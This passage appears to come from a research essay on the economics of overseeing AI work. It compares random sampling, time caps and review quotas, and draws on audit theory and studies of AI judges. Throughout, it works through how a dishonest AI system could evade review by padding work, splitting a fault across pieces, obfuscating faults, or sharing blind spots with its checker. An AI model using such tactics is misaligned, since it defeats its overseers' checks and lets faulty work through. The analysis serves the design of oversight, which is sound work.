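| Half-hour cap, default rejection | 80% | 90% | 0% if reviewers see the pieces separately | 100% |
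| Quota of review hours | 80% | 80% | 0% if reviewers see the pieces separately | 80%, or less if padding hides the fault |

The budget is too small to review every item, even if the system does nothing to make checking harder. If the intricate items come first, reviewers finish 46 of them, and the other 154 items are accepted unread.

Random sampling removes the advantage of coming last, but extra work still lowers coverage. The added items bring the total review work to 300 hours, and the padding brings it to 433. If a fault is split so that it shows only when someone reads two pieces together, the overseer has to draw both to catch it, which happens a quarter of the time.

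Under the half-hour cap, making an item harder to check only gets it refused. Adding filler items doesn't help the AI either, because reviewers can open only 200 of the 400 and refuse the rest, so the filler displaces useful work. But the cap also excludes honest work, since the overseer refuses the 60 intricate items even if all 200 are sound.

Splitting items can defeat the cap. An honest system could cut an intricate item into five pieces of 26 minutes each, which would fit under the cap but take the same total time to review. A dishonest system could spread a fault over two pieces that each look sound. The overseer can treat pieces that depend on each other as one item, but it needs a reliable list of the dependencies.

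The cap also doesn't prevent obfuscation. If half an hour of review finds a well-hidden fault only 40% of the time, 60% of such faults get through with no change in the hours recorded on timesheets. Reviewers who tire over 200 separate decisions would miss more.

### Charging for checking time

With a quota, an honest system can get all 140 straightforward items checked in 70 hours and 13 intricate ones in the remaining 30. The overseer therefore accepts 153 sound items, compared with 140 under the cap. If each intricate item is worth five straightforward ones, the system can instead submit 46 intricate items, which the cap would have excluded.

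Filler uses up the quota, and splitting an item doesn't reduce the time counted against it. Padding a faulty item from 30 to 130 minutes uses time that could have covered about three more straightforward items. Suppose the padding also lowers the chance of detection from 80% to 40%. Padding then benefits the system only if getting the fault accepted is worth more to it than about eight accepted items. A quota can therefore discourage routine padding, but it can't deter a system that has one very valuable fault to hide.

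An overseer could also subtract a penalty for checking time from the system's reward. Under random sampling, reviewers spend 100 hours however much the system delivers, so a penalty based on hours actually spent would never change. The overseer therefore has to base the penalty on the hours a full check would take, which it can estimate from the sample.

Suppose an accepted item earns 1 and each detected fault loses 100. Starting from 200 hours of work, an extra hour lowers the detection probability by about 0.2 percentage points. A system hiding one fault therefore gains about 0.2 from that hour, and a penalty of 0.2 per hour removes the gain. With this penalty, an honest intricate item earns 0.57 instead of 1. A system hiding 20 faults would gain about 4 from each extra hour, and a penalty large enough to cancel that would exceed the reward for even straightforward honest work.

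Both kinds of charge also reward work that reviewers approve quickly. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write persuasive errors under similar pressure, so an overseer who charges for review time needs to keep measuring q by planting faults.

### When random checks and favourable defaults are best

Economists use the term *costly state verification* for the problem of when to pay for a check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a borrower whose income others can learn only by paying for an audit. A borrower that expects no audit will claim whatever income leads to the smallest payment, so the contract must set a single payment for all unaudited cases. If audits are predictable, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either pays a fixed sum without an audit or says it can't pay and is audited.

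Random audits can do better. Suppose a borrower owes 100 but claims it can pay only 20, and would have to pay 160 if an audit exposed a lie. If the lender audits 57% of such claims, lying costs the borrower as much on average as paying the debt, so the lender can skip the other 43%.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) finds that efficient schemes for collecting payments from people of unknown wealth also use random audits and give rebates after an audit. Rewarding confirmed honesty is useful when the overseer cannot increase the penalty. Suppose honest work earns 1, and a faulty item earns 2 if it gets through and nothing if reviewers catch it. If reviewers check a random half of the items and catch 80% of the faulty ones they check, the chance of detection is 40% and cheating earns an average of 1.2. A bonus of 0.6 for every checked item that passes raises the honest average to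 1.3 but the cheating average only to 1.26, because a faulty item passes only 20% of checks.

Accepting some claims unchecked can also make sense. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider people who report their own scores between 0 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.6, anyone who claims 0.6 or less receives 0.6 without a check. Above 0.6, the chance of an audit rises with the claim, to 25% at 0.8 and 40% at 1, and anyone caught lying gets nothing. Every exaggerated claim earns 0.6 on average, so nobody gains by lying.

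In an example based on US incomes, Meir and colleagues raise the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.75, which lowers the share of taxpayers audited from 30% to 14.6% and increases the average error in people's grades from zero to 0.003. An overseer could similarly let a system declare some work to be low-value, accept that work for a small fixed reward, and save its checks for work the system declares to be more valuable. But this suits only work whose faults can do little harm, because the small reward limits the system's gain but not the damage a fault could do.

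In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) finds a three-part rule for an inspector who can commit to a plan. The inspector passes the most efficient agents without inspection, inspects intermediate ones at random and rewards them if they report truthfully, and excludes the least efficient.

### When the default favours work that is hard to check

These models normally take the cost of a check as given. In Townsend's model, the cost can be constant or depend on the size of the payment, but the borrower can't put effort into raising it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also assumes a fixed cost per check for AI work. It justifies this assumption for mathematics and code with unit tests, and finds that the cost doesn't change the best division of the proceeds.

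Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, show that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the auditor. This result assumes that an audit always exposes a false report, so it doesn't carry over to the models in which violators respond to higher penalties by hiding. They also find no advantage in setting audit rates after seeing the reports, but they assume that no single agent can noticeably change the mix of reports. That assumption fails when one AI system produces all the work.

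*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows how much the assumption of fixed costs can matter. A principal has one good to give to one of several agents, and each agent knows how valuable the good would be in its hands. Under the best rule, the principal names a favoured agent, who gets the good unchecked if no other agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and gives it the good if the claim is true.

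The principal checks the favoured agent least often, so an agent that is expensive to check is more likely to be favoured. Suppose AI systems A and B compete for a task, the value of each system's work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and checking A costs 0.02.

| | Checking B costs 0.01 | Checking B costs 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured system | A | B |
| Chance that B gets the task if its work is worthless | 0% | 34% |
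| Chance that B gets the task, averaged over all values | 49% | 52% |

If B could choose how much effort its work takes to check, the rule would reward it for being hard to check, and nearly all of the benefit would go to poor work. An overseer could avoid this by basing the default on a measure of effort the system can't influence, such as the time reviewers usually need to check independent systems' work on the same task.

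### Many quick verdicts or a few careful ones

When the overseer is training a model, the budget pays for labels, the verdicts the model learns from. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested whether to buy many cheap, weak labels or a few careful ones. They set imaginary prices of $1 for a careful label and $0.10 for a weak one. A small language model produced the weak labels, and the researchers used both kinds to train a larger model on classification tasks such as answering science questions.

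| Budget | Best use |
|---|---|
| $64 or less | Weak labels only |
| From $256 to less than $1,024 | A mixture |
| $1,024 or more | Careful labels only |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 careful ones, about nine to one, and the model reached 77% accuracy. Weak labels taught the model roughly what the task was, but after enough of them, another dollar was better spent on careful labels. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general-knowledge test with ten examples, which supports Shlegeris's suggestion that overseers could train capable models on a small number of very careful verdicts.

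The weak labels contained a small model's ordinary mistakes, and nobody had arranged the work to cause them. Extra verdicts help only if they don't share the same errors, and a strategic AI could arrange its work so that they do. An overseer who expects strategic behaviour should therefore start using careful labels earlier than these thresholds suggest.

Another way to save on labels is to ask for one overall score instead of a separate score for each criterion. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) analyses this choice for a simple statistical model. In this model, whether overall scores are worth buying depends on their relative price and noise, and on how they combine the criteria. Their benefit is limited even when they are very cheap, because an overall score measures only one combination of the criteria, and the overseer still needs separate scores to learn the rest.

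### Do AI checkers enlarge the budget?

AI judges can save reviewers a lot of time if the overseer only wants to know the average quality of the work. *AURA* (2026) describes a method that chooses, as it goes, about 3% of an AI judge's verdicts for people to verify. In most tests, it roughly matched or beat methods that used far more human verification.

The saving in expert reviews depends on how well the AI predicts what an expert would say. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a comparison in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. If we treat these figures as correlations and AI ratings as free, estimating the average as precisely as 100 expert reviews without AI would take 26 expert reviews at the upper end of that range and 97 at the lower end.

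Catching individual faults is harder, because a person usually has to confirm what the AI reports. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on every code change in its internal repositories. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that about 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive. The reviewer can list only the most serious issues or every possible issue, which finds more real faults but produces many false alarms. Trębacz's rule is that a comment's benefit should outweigh the effort of verifying it, allowing for the harm it does if it is wrong. Trębacz once spent an hour checking a comment that looked mistaken before finding that the AI was right.

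Suppose an AI checker takes six minutes of reviewers' time per item, as in an earlier example. The checker then uses 20 of the 100 hours, so reviewers can fully check only 40% of the items instead of 50%.

| Share of faults the AI checker finds | Detection by people and AI together |
|---|---|
| No AI checker | 40% |
| 50%, independently of what people find | 66% |
| 12%, independently | 40% |
| None, because it shares the coding system's blind spots | 32% |

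The case in the last row is a real possibility at OpenAI. Trębacz points out that the same model writes and reviews code there, and warns that it might therefore write faulty code that its own reviews don't catch. Developers are also starting to treat the AI's approval as proof that a change is safe. OpenAI monitors how many reported issues developers leave unfixed, and Trębacz says this isn't yet a major problem. But that measure covers only faults the reviewer reported, so it can't reveal faults that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

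*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to check AI work can create false confidence. In its model, more computing power makes AI checks cheaper, so companies count more work as verified. If the checker and the system that did the work fail in the same ways, quality can decline while the share of verified work appears stable. The paper doesn't measure how closely real AI checkers' errors match those of the systems they check, so it doesn't show how large this risk is.

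Adding AI checkers helps only if they make different errors. Checkers from different developers are more likely to, though similar training data could give them the same blind spots. The overseer can estimate how many errors they all miss by having people fully check a random sample of the work they approved. Catalini and colleagues expect expert time to remain scarce and think overseers will have to ration it through sampling and automated tests.

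### The case against refusing by default

The main objection to default rejection is that it throws away sound work. Suppose one item in ten is faulty, among both straightforward and intricate work. Random sampling accepts all 180 sound items and lets through 12 faulty ones. The half-hour cap rejects 54 sound items and lets through about three faulty ones. The cap is therefore better if missing a faulty item does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If the system responds to sampling by padding its work, sampling lets through 16 faulty items, and the cap is better above a ratio of about four. Faults in a payment program would easily do that much harm, but faults in a set of rough drafts probably wouldn't.

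A second objection comes from *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024), which studies a fixed number of checks. Suppose 18 applicants want ten permits, and an official can check only eight applicants. The official could award eight permits on merit, check all eight winners, and draw lots among the remaining ten applicants for the other two permits. Lying would then be pointless, and an honest weak applicant would have a one in five chance in the lottery.

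The official doesn't need that much deterrence. The official could award nine permits on merit, check eight of the winners at random, and draw lots for the last permit. A liar would escape the check one time in nine, and an honest weak applicant would win the lottery one time in nine, so lying would give no advantage. By the same reasoning, an overseer that accepts only checked work may be refusing sound work it could safely accept.

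This argument assumes that applicants can't make the checks take longer. If padding cut the number of checks from eight to four, a liar would escape five times in nine. The overseer can safely accept unchecked work only if the system can't lower coverage this way.

Strict rules also create pressure for exceptions, because a manager with a deadline and 60 refused items will want to let some through. Suppose the overseer waives the rule for some refused items without reading them. A faulty straightforward item has a 20% chance of passing a normal half-hour check, so the AI benefits from padding it beyond the cap once the overseer waives more than 20% of refusals, or 12 of the 60. A refusal must also stop the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a gate that blocks a change from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change still goes ahead.

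One response is to plan for exceptions and review each one fully. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that when audits use few enough resources, the best rule for a biased agent is a threshold with an escape clause. An overseer could ask the system to declare which items need more than half an hour of review. Reviewers would then save the 30 hours they now waste on items they can't finish, enough to review 13 of those 60 items fully. The overseer could choose the 13 at random and refuse the rest.

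A system would gain little by passing off a faulty straightforward item as intricate. The item would have about a 4% chance of being drawn and then passing the full check, compared with 20% under the normal cap. The pretense would help the system only if the added complexity cut reviewers' chance of finding the fault to below 8%.

The overseer can also let the system resubmit refused work in a form that is quicker to check, for instance with better tests or a machine-checked proof. This uses more computing time but saves reviewers' time, which is usually worthwhile. But some sound work has no short justification, and the overseer must then spend more hours on it or do without it, as with the sensitivity limit in Li and colleagues' debates.
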